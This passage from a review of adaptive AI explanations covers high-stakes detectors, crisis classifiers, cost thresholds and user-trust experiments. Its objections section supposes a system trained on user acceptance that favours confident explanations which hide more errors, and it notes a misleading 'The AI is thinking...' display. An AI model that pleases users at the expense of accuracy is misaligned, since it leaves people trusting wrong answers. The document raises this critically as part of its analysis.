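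Asking about the user's situation avoids the first of these problems. "Are you taking warfarin now?" has a factual answer, and it would distinguish a patient from someone reading a novel better than any analysis of their wording. Asking before every reply would be tiresome, so it makes most sense when the clues conflict and the answer would change what the system shows.

### Rules, classifiers and rubrics

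The simplest detector is a keyword rule, which flags any question that contains a word from a list. It takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it doesn't consider context. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with high stakes. A language model can also read the conversation and judge it against a written rubric.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared these methods. They count an interaction as high-stakes if what the model does or writes could have substantial real-world consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10. The researchers used the examples to train probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The simplest one averages over the whole conversation:

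$$\text{Score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\theta^{\top}a_s\right)$$

Here $S$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, $a_s$ is the list of numbers the model computes for token $s$, $\theta$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A version that gives some tokens more weight than others worked slightly better. The chatbot already computes the numbers in $a_s$, so running a probe takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run a separate, medium-sized language model.

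McKenzie and colleagues tested the detectors on six collections of text, including doctors' notes, social media posts and conversations with chatbots. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes example at random, the weighted probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time. The best prompted language model did so 93% of the time. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse. Simple word counts had sorted the training examples with 89% accuracy, because words such as "crisis" were typical of the high-stakes examples and "whiskers" of the low-stakes ones, but such words are less reliable clues in real conversations.

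The methods can also be combined. A probe can score every conversation and pass only those with the least certain scores to a trained language model. In one comparison, sending the model 40% of cases gave results as good as sending it all of them.

These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The researchers discarded examples that GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7, so the data contained no borderline cases. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a detector could score well by learning how GPT-4o labels examples. When two of the researchers rated the same example, they agreed on whether the stakes were high or low 78% of the time, while the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time.

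GPT-4o judged how high-stakes the situation was from a prompt that did not define the term. Scoring the size of the harm, its reversibility and the likelihood of action separately would at least show where raters disagree. The labels are also less useful for deciding when to explain because some of the test data consists of requests for harmful content, such as help with harassing people, where a correct answer causes the harm. A developer concerned with the consequences of errors would need to label examples for that purpose.

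Detectors can also perform worse on new material. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained similar probes on the same data. The probes scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar material, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a separate set of conversations. McKenzie and colleagues' probe for a larger model had scored about 0.96 on that set. Model size may explain the difference, though their probe for a much smaller model still averaged 0.887 across all six collections.

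### How reliably can software spot a crisis?

McKenzie and colleagues included law and finance in their training examples but did not report accuracy for either topic. Researchers have studied mental-health crises more closely, and these are more clearly defined than high stakes in general.

In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models read 3,000 items and decided whether each contained a crisis. All three agreed on 93% of the items, but agreement was easy because most items contained no crisis. Claude flagged 16.2% of the items, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%, so GPT-5 did not flag at least a third of the items that Claude did. Even when the models agreed, they were not necessarily right, since all three could miss the same veiled remark. A smaller model that runs on a local computer detected 92% of crises.

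Detectors do worst in the middle of the severity range. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) sorted texts about suicide by severity and scored each method with F1, a measure that is high only if a method finds most cases and raises few false alarms. Ordinary moderation tools scored 0.71 to 0.73 on suicide attempts, though they overused that label. On passive suicidal thoughts, which fall between general distress and active intent, all methods scored between 0.15 and 0.32. Some of those errors may have done little harm, because a tool that mistakes passive thoughts for something more serious still detects the danger.

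Small tests are easy to misread. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) checked a crisis detector on 40 social media posts, of which 10 contained no crisis. The detector labelled all 10 "no crisis", but only 77% of the posts it gave that label were actually free of crisis. These figures imply that it labelled 13 posts "no crisis", so it missed 3 of the 30 crises and raised no false alarms. The paper instead describes the result as a slight tendency towards false alarms and calls this bias desirable.

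Misses are hard to count in real use because nobody reviews the conversations that a detector does not flag. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health AI, used a language model to recheck conversations that the safety classifier had not flagged, and psychologists reviewed the ones it marked as suspicious. Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how either system had classified them. If such a sample contains no misses, the true miss rate is below 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

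If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved a crisis, or 200 in all, the random sample alone could not rule out that the system missed 100 of them, which is 0.5% of all conversations. The targeted search is therefore needed too.

### Detecting the need for an explanation

Some researchers try to detect the need for an explanation instead of the stakes. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, labelled 5,564 reviews and found that 5.1% expressed this need. They then compared BERT, an older language model that they trained to detect such reviews, with a rule that flagged any review containing a question mark or the word "why".

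| Detector and test | Needs detected | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule, half the reviews expressing a need | 92% | 94% |
| BERT, half the reviews expressing a need | 94% | 93% |
| Keyword rule, new apps, 5% expressing a need | 67% | 39% |
| BERT, new apps, 5% expressing a need | 79% | 37% |

A smaller share of the keyword rule's flags were correct in the second test, mainly because needs for explanation were rarer there. The rule wrongly flagged 6% of reviews without such a need in the first test and 5% in the second, so it was no more prone to false alarms. Even if it had been as accurate on the new apps as in the first test, only about 44% of its flags would have been correct.

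Longer word lists don't solve this. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Deters and colleagues, 2025) used hundreds of phrases to search 2,366 reviews of navigation apps. The search found 83% of the needs for explanation, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Many people also never ask a question. In *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider, 2026), a third of the reviews with a need (728 of 2,185) express it only indirectly, for example by remarking that the app keeps asking for a location for no clear reason.

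Human judges are uncertain too. In a study by Unterbusch and colleagues, two people labelled each of 485 reviews and agreed on 95% of them. But of the 37 reviews where at least one labeller saw a need for explanation, both saw it in only 13.

How often users need an explanation also depends on where researchers look. *From App Features to Explanation Needs* (2025) found such a need in 66 of 495 recent app reviews (13%). App reviews differ from questions to a chatbot because reviewers are often complaining about something that has already happened. Most systems that decide for themselves when to explain are still only proposals. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies of software that explains its own behaviour and found few working implementations and no standard way to evaluate them.

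### Why most flags can be wrong

High-stakes questions are probably a small share of what people ask a chatbot. Suppose they make up 2%, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it would flag 18 of the 20 high-stakes ones and 49 of the other 980, so 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, would be right.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends on an explanation she didn't need. Let $M$ be the cost of a miss, and $P$ the probability that a question is high-stakes. Explaining more wastes $F$ with probability $1-P$, and not explaining costs $M$ with probability $P$. It therefore pays to explain more when

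$$P \times M > (1-P) \times F, \quad \text{which means} \quad P > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act when the chance that a question is high-stakes exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. That chance is 27% for a flagged question and 2 in 933, or about 0.2%, for an unflagged one. The system should therefore act on its flags even though nearly three quarters of them are wrong.

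The table compares this detector with the best probe and the best language model in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, both set to flag only 1% of low-stakes cases. In the last column, each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 20.

| Policy, for 1,000 questions | High-stakes questions flagged, of 20 | False alarms | Flags that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never explain more | 0 | 0 | – | 400 |
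| Always explain more | 20 | 980 | 2% | 980 |
| Detector in the example | 18 | 49 | 27% | 89 |
| Best probe (catches 43%) | 8.6 | 9.8 | 47% | 238 |
| Best language model (catches 55%) | 11 | 9.8 | 53% | 190 |

Strict settings make flags more trustworthy but produce worse results, because they miss about half of the high-stakes questions. McKenzie and colleagues note that their probes catch far more if designers tolerate more false alarms. Strict settings suit responses that take more resources, such as sending the conversation to a human reviewer. If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, review would be justified only when the chance of a high-stakes question was above 33%, so a 27% chance would not be enough.

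$M$ covers only the harm that an explanation would have prevented. Suppose a wrong answer would cost the patient $10,000, 1% of answers are wrong, and an explanation prevents a fifth of the harm. Then $M$ is $20. If an unnecessary explanation wastes $0.50 of someone's time, $M$ is 40 times $F$ and the threshold is 2.4%. If an explanation prevents no harm, $M$ is zero and showing it is never worthwhile, however serious the question. Some explanations in the experiments made people accept more wrong answers, which would make $M$ negative.

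A detector's score isn't necessarily the probability $P$ that the rule requires. Many detectors learn from data in which half the examples are high-stakes. If $b$ is the real share of high-stakes questions, the score needs adjusting:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

When $b$ is 2%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of only 2%, and the 5% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.71. This conversion works only if the scores were accurate on the original data. McKenzie and colleagues' probes consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's ratings, so a developer would have to correct for that first.

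### Casual wording and late clues

A question's wording can hide how serious it is. A patient might write, "quick q, can i have an advil w my blood thinner lol". Advil is a brand of ibuprofen, but the message doesn't use the name a leaflet would give for either drug, and it shows no sign of urgency. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on about a hundred difficult prompts they had written, and found that humour sometimes lowered the score of serious content. Mild words, as in "minor wound", could do the same. Wording could also make a trivial question look serious. When someone asked whether it was wrong to have used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, the probe classed the question as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

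Sometimes a question's wording doesn't show that the stakes are high. A request for a share price looks routine, but McKenzie and colleagues count it as high-stakes if an agent is supplying prices to a trading company. Their probes often missed such cases. The developer of the trading tool knows how people will use it and could set a lower threshold for treating questions as high-stakes across the whole product.

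A conversation can also become high-stakes partway through. Suppose a system scores each message separately, and nine messages about holiday plans each score 0.05 before one about chest pain scores 0.95. The average is 0.14, which is too low to indicate danger. Using the highest score would catch the message about chest pain, but a single misleading word such as "emergency" could also set off an alarm. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used the highest score generally did worse than those that took the whole text into account.

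Information that comes later can also change the stakes of earlier advice. If a patient asks what helps with a headache, a chatbot may suggest ibuprofen. Three messages later, she mentions that she takes warfarin, which makes the ibuprofen dangerous. A system that scores only the newest message might not flag it. To catch the danger, the system would have to check its previous answers against each new fact.

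### Privacy and unequal errors

A system could recognise the patient more reliably by searching her old chats, her emails or a linked health app. But a record that she takes warfarin suggests a heart condition or a history of blood clots, which she may not want a chatbot company to store. McKenzie and colleagues warn that detectors for users' vulnerabilities or private emotions could make manipulation and surveillance easier. A list of people in financial distress could help a debt adviser, but a fraudster could also use it to find victims.

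Even a correct inference can harm a user if the answer reveals it. If a chatbot infers from a user's questions that she is pregnant and adds pregnancy warnings to an answer about cheese, anyone who sees her screen may find out. A more private design would use only the current conversation and store the stakes score without the reasons for it. It would miss some people a fuller profile would identify. Asking "Are you taking any other medicines?" would help identify some of them while letting them decide what to reveal.

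Detectors may also serve some people worse than others. McKenzie and colleagues wrote their training examples in English, Hindi, German and French, and found that the language made no significant difference to accuracy. But GPT-4o generated the text, and it may not write Hindi the way a worried Hindi speaker would. Judging the stakes can also require cultural knowledge. On a collection of prompts that often did, the researchers agreed with one another about the stakes only 58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

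An overall detection rate can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 90% of high-stakes questions are in English, and a detector catches 92% of those but only 72% of the ones in other languages. Its overall rate is still 90%, as in the earlier example, yet people who write in other languages are three and a half times as likely to have a high-stakes question missed. To find this gap, a developer has to measure each group separately, which requires labelled examples from each, though perhaps not many. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding just 32 examples from the setting where a detector would be used, but they did not test whether this also works for an underrepresented language.

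## Do explanations that adapt to the question and the user work better?

Adaptive explanations have improved people's decisions in several experiments. But in the most successful ones, the system had information a chatbot usually lacks, such as whether its advice was wrong or how much the user trusted it.

Adaptation works as a loop. The system estimates the situation, chooses whether to explain and in what form, observes how the user responds, and updates its estimates. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, spell out each step in COMPASS, a system that explains work plans for teams of robots and people, for example on a building site. COMPASS starts with the user's role and a prediction of how attentive the user is. It then picks the level of detail, tone and format that such a user is most likely to accept, and a language model writes the explanation. The user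 can accept or reject it, and COMPASS updates its estimate of how often people in that role accept each option:

$$\text{Estimated acceptance} = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}$$

In an illustrative scenario, AI experts accept 29 explanations written as paragraphs and reject 8, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 30/39, or 77%. After further feedback brings the totals to 34 accepted and 57 rejected, the estimate falls to 35/93, or 38%, and COMPASS switches to step-by-step lists. COMPASS therefore learns what people accept, which may differ from what helps them decide.

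### The choices available

| Choice | What the user gets | Where it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details on request | A short answer and a button for more | Routine questions | People who need the details may not press the button |
| Automatic expansion | An explanation that opens by itself | High stakes or an uncertain answer | It takes time to read and may persuade more than it informs |
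| Sources first | A link and the supporting passage above any explanation | Claims that a document can settle | The source may be poor |
| Reasons for and against | The case for the answer and the case against it | Questions where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake | It can raise doubts about right answers |
| Answering first | The AI's answer only after the user has given one | Users who know the subject | It is slow, and many people dislike it |
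| Referral | The name of someone to ask | Serious harm, or facts the system can't obtain | It takes up another person's time |

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, or interrupting a quick judgement so that people think before they accept it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that it reduced overreliance more than simply showing explanations did, but that people tended to like and trust the more helpful designs less. People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most.

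Details on request have a similar weakness, because people often don't open them. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found that people high in need for cognition opened optional AI advice 52% of the time, compared with 21% for everyone else. Many users would therefore miss a warning that everyone needs if they had to click a button to see it.

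### Software that learns which help to give

Buçinca and colleagues collected those figures while training software to choose the type of help. Participants had to pick the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The software could give no help, show an explanation without a recommendation, show a recommendation with an explanation, or show both if the participant asked for them.

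First, 142 people received different types of help at random. The researchers used the results to train policies, which are rules for choosing the help in each situation. A policy took into account the person's need for cognition, initial knowledge and progress so far, the topic of the question, and whether the AI's recommendation was right. Its goal depended on a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\text{Reward} = (1-\lambda) \times \text{correct now} + \lambda \times \text{correct later without help}$$

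With $\lambda$ at 0, the policy optimized only for correct decisions now. In an experiment with 316 people, those who had this policy made more correct decisions than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. A second experiment, with 964 people, confirmed this and found that the policy also beat choosing the help at random, so variety alone did not explain the improvement. Some groups did better than the AI alone. In the second experiment, for example, people low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

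Policies that aimed for learning ($\lambda = 1$) were less successful. They led to better results than the accuracy policy on later questions only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition.

The accuracy policy worked mainly by withholding advice when the AI was wrong. It could do this because the researchers had marked which recommendations were wrong, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. There were only two plans to choose from, so a system that could detect a wrong recommendation could recommend the other plan instead. The experiments therefore suggest how much adaptation could achieve with perfect information, whereas a real system would have to estimate its own reliability.

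### When should the AI's confidence be visible?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a system that had only such an estimate. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false and could search the web. They also saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. The table shows how often people would be right at three of these probabilities, according to the August 2026 version of the paper.

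| AI's probability that the statement is true | Right if people simply follow the AI | Right when people use the AI's probability and their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and slightly less accurate when it was confident, so the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people. The researchers predicted that this policy would be right 75.1% of the time if people saw the AI's probability for their cases, and 74.8% if they did not.

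A chatbot can't decide whether the patient takes the ibuprofen tablet, so the policies that leave every decision to people are more relevant to her. Those policies had a predicted accuracy of 67.3% when the AI gave no information about individual statements, 73.2% when it gave one of three probabilities (low, middle or high), and 73.5% when it gave the exact probability. A second experiment tested all five policies, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

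Hiding the AI's confidence in selected cases therefore brought no benefit when people made every decision. People spent less time on statements when the AI was confident, but seeing its confidence helped them more than the reduced effort hurt them. Showing three levels of confidence worked almost as well as showing an exact figure, which suggests a chatbot could use a simple label if its confidence were equally well adjusted. The experiment did not include explanations in words, which may affect people differently from a probability.

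Better models also change the best policy. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best policy sent far fewer cases to people, and the best combination of person and AI was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### Adjusting to the user's trust

People who trust an AI too much need different help from people who trust it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) studied lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written descriptions. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When doctors had first disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was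 low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its advice when a user's trust was below 5 and reasons to doubt the advice when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation improved decisions when they were given at those times. Reasons for the advice worked less well when people saw them every time, and in the diagnosis task, showing them every time made doctors less accurate overall. This is direct evidence that the same explanation can help or harm depending on when people see it.

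Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and gave the most common answer. If trust was high, it showed a line of reasoning that led to the other answer, if there was one. The results below cover questions on which the user initially disagreed with the model.

| Trust before the question | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
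|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Correct final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, but this design does not protect users when all ten lines of reasoning lead to the same wrong answer. The comparison is also imperfect because the explanations can change people's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may come from different kinds of people than those in the other.

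Part of the benefit may also come from waiting. In the tests of supporting reasons, people had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without any explanation improved decisions when trust was high. When trust was low, showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help, and the message was misleading because the AI did no extra thinking.

The biggest practical problem is measuring how much a user trusts a chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar clues, but no method achieved an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. Users could rate their trust after every answer, but few would want to. Most users also never learn whether an answer was right, so their trust may change for reasons other than accuracy.

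### Adapting to preferences and prior knowledge

*Selective Explanations* (2023) tested a way to shorten explanations by including only the parts of a model's reasoning that the user would consider relevant. In one experiment, the selection was based on input from a panel of similar users instead of the participants themselves. Selective explanations showed promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions. However, some of the benefit came from letting participants give their own input, perhaps because saying what matters makes people think about the problem, as cognitive forcing does.

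In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) adapted explanations to the AI's confidence. Their 44 participants watched videos filmed from another person's point of view, imagined being that person, and accepted or dismissed suggestions on a simulated smartwatch. In the adaptive version, a short explanation with icons opened automatically when the AI's confidence was low. Otherwise, participants had to press a button to see it.

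Participants' satisfaction with the AI's suggestions was 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale in this version than when the same explanation was always visible. Thirty disliked the extra effort, and one called the button "an unnecessary step". But 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations, and participants did not rank the adaptive version significantly lower than the two with permanent explanations.

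People also accepted suggestions about six percentage points more often when the short explanation was always visible. The study did not measure whether they were right to accept them, so the increase could be a benefit or a sign of overreliance. Wang and colleagues warn that the extra trust may be superficial.

Even explanations tailored to people's own requests got mixed ratings. In a survey by Vázquez and colleagues, 32 people rated an explanation's detail, tone and format, chose what they would prefer, and then rated a new version based on those choices. For the building-site plan, ratings rose 21 times and fell 10 times among the 15 AI experts, but rose 3 times and fell 7 times among the four finance and management experts. These changes are hard to interpret because people first rated how appropriate each feature was, and later whether it was better. The survey tested preferences that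 people stated, so it doesn't show whether predicting their attention helps.

Another option is to leave out what the user already knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed robots that keep a list of what they have explained to each person and estimate the chance that the person still remembers it:

$$P(\text{remembers}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

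Here $t$ is the time since the explanation and $\lambda$ is now the rate of forgetting. If the chance is 90% after one week, it is about 66% after four. The robots give shorter explanations when the chance is high. The researchers tested this only in simulated conversations, and the method assumes that people learn whatever a robot tells them. A chatbot that made the same assumption could leave out a warning the patient had never read.

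### One drug question, two displays

No trial has tested the design below, which applies the evidence on adaptation and the findings on sources and reasoning to the question about ibuprofen and warfarin.

| Part of the display | For someone writing a novel | For someone about to take the tablet | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | "No, together they raise the risk of serious bleeding." | "Don't take it. Together they raise the risk of serious bleeding." | A wrong guess about the stakes never removes the warning |
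| Explanation | On request | One sentence on clotting and the stomach lining | It shows that protecting her stomach would not remove the whole risk |
| Source | A plain link | The leaflet's warning, quoted next to the link | She can check the claim without searching for it |
| Limits | None | "I don't know your medical history or what else you take." | These facts could change the advice |
| Referral | None | "A pharmacist can suggest a safer painkiller." | She still has a headache and needs an alternative |
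| Reasoning summary | On request | On request | It could persuade her without giving her anything to check |

Asking the patient to answer first would only delay her, because she has no special knowledge to draw on. That approach would suit a pharmacist who wanted to test her own judgement. Giving the patient reasons for and against taking the tablet would also work badly, because the risk is well established and the reasons in favour might tempt her to take it. Reasons for and against would be more useful for a new drug with little evidence about how it interacts with warfarin.

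Suppose the system can't tell which person is asking and estimates a 20% chance that the person is about to take the tablet. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should show the fuller version whenever that chance is above about 5%, so it should show it here. It could then ask, "Are you taking warfarin now?" Because the question comes after the answer, nobody has to reply before seeing the warning, and the novelist loses only a few seconds.

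The system should adapt to what the user does next. If the patient replies, "But it's only one tablet", the system should address that point and ask whether she has already taken it. If she has, it should focus on getting her advice from a pharmacist or doctor rather than on explaining, and on getting her emergency help if she has signs of serious bleeding. If she leaves without opening the leaflet, that doesn't show whether she believed the warning or ignored it, so the system shouldn't hide the link the next time she asks about medicines.

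### Objections to adaptation

Users may not understand why the display has changed. If an answer about one medicine comes with a leaflet and the next doesn't, the patient might conclude that no leaflet exists. A short label such as "More detail because this is about medicines" would help without revealing a guess about her health. Srinivasan and Thomason also recommend telling people when a system is estimating their trust. Disclosure alone may not be enough, because a company could use the same estimate to decide when to push a product.

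A more serious risk is that people come to treat missing detail as a sign of safety. Once the patient is used to seeing warnings with dangerous combinations, she may relax when a system that has misjudged the stakes shows none. Let $d$ be the share of high-stakes questions that the system recognises, $g$ the average benefit of the extra material when it appears, and $h$ the average harm from false reassurance when it doesn't. For high-stakes questions, adaptation helps overall only if

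$$d \times g > (1-d) \times h$$

A system that recognises 90% of these questions helps overall unless the harm $h$ is more than nine times the benefit. One that recognises 43%, as the best probe does at its strict setting, does net harm once $h$ exceeds about three quarters of the benefit. The trials did not measure $h$ separately, but keeping the essential warning in every version, as in the design above, would reduce it.

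Extra reasoning can also persuade people of a wrong answer when a mistake would do the most harm. In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more when they always got explanations without recommendations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. When the stakes are high, the best solution is for the system to point users to a passage to check, a fact it lacks or a person to ask before it offers more arguments for its own answer.

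A system that learns from users' reactions may come to favour whatever explanations please them. Suppose users accept 80% of confident explanations, which expose one error in ten, and 60% of plainer ones, which expose four in ten. A system trained to maximise acceptance would choose the confident style. Developers could reward correct decisions instead, as Buçinca and colleagues did, but that requires questions with known answers. Clicks and ratings are available for every conversation, so commercial developers will be tempted to use them.

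A control for more detail that is always visible in the same place partly answers each objection. It lets users correct the system's guess and see that more explanation is available. People who want long explanations could also make them the default. But the control helps only people who use it, and someone who is wrongly confident in an answer has little reason to, so it shouldn't replace automatic warnings.

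### What a fair test would measure

Average accuracy can hide the harm that matters most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are high-stakes. An adaptive system raises correct decisions on the other 980 from 90% to 92%, but lowers them on those 20 from 80% to 60%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 89.8% to 91.4%. A fair test would need extra high-stakes questions, since a random sample would contain too few, and would report these outcomes separately:

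- **Decisions:** how often people accept right answers and wrong ones, at both high and low stakes
- **Missed cases:** what people do when the system wrongly treats a serious question as trivial
- **Effort:** how much time people spend, including those who needed only the answer
- **Understanding:** what people can explain or do later without the AI
- **Control:** whether people notice that the display has changed and can find what it left out
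- **Satisfaction:** what people like, without counting it as evidence that they decided better

If an adaptive system beats unexplained answers, that shows only that some explanation helps. To show that adapting helps, it should also beat a version that varies its explanations at random and the best fixed display, such as a short answer that always comes with a warning and a source. The system should have to estimate stakes and confidence itself, so that the results reflect its errors. The test should last for weeks, because users need time to decide what a missing explanation means.
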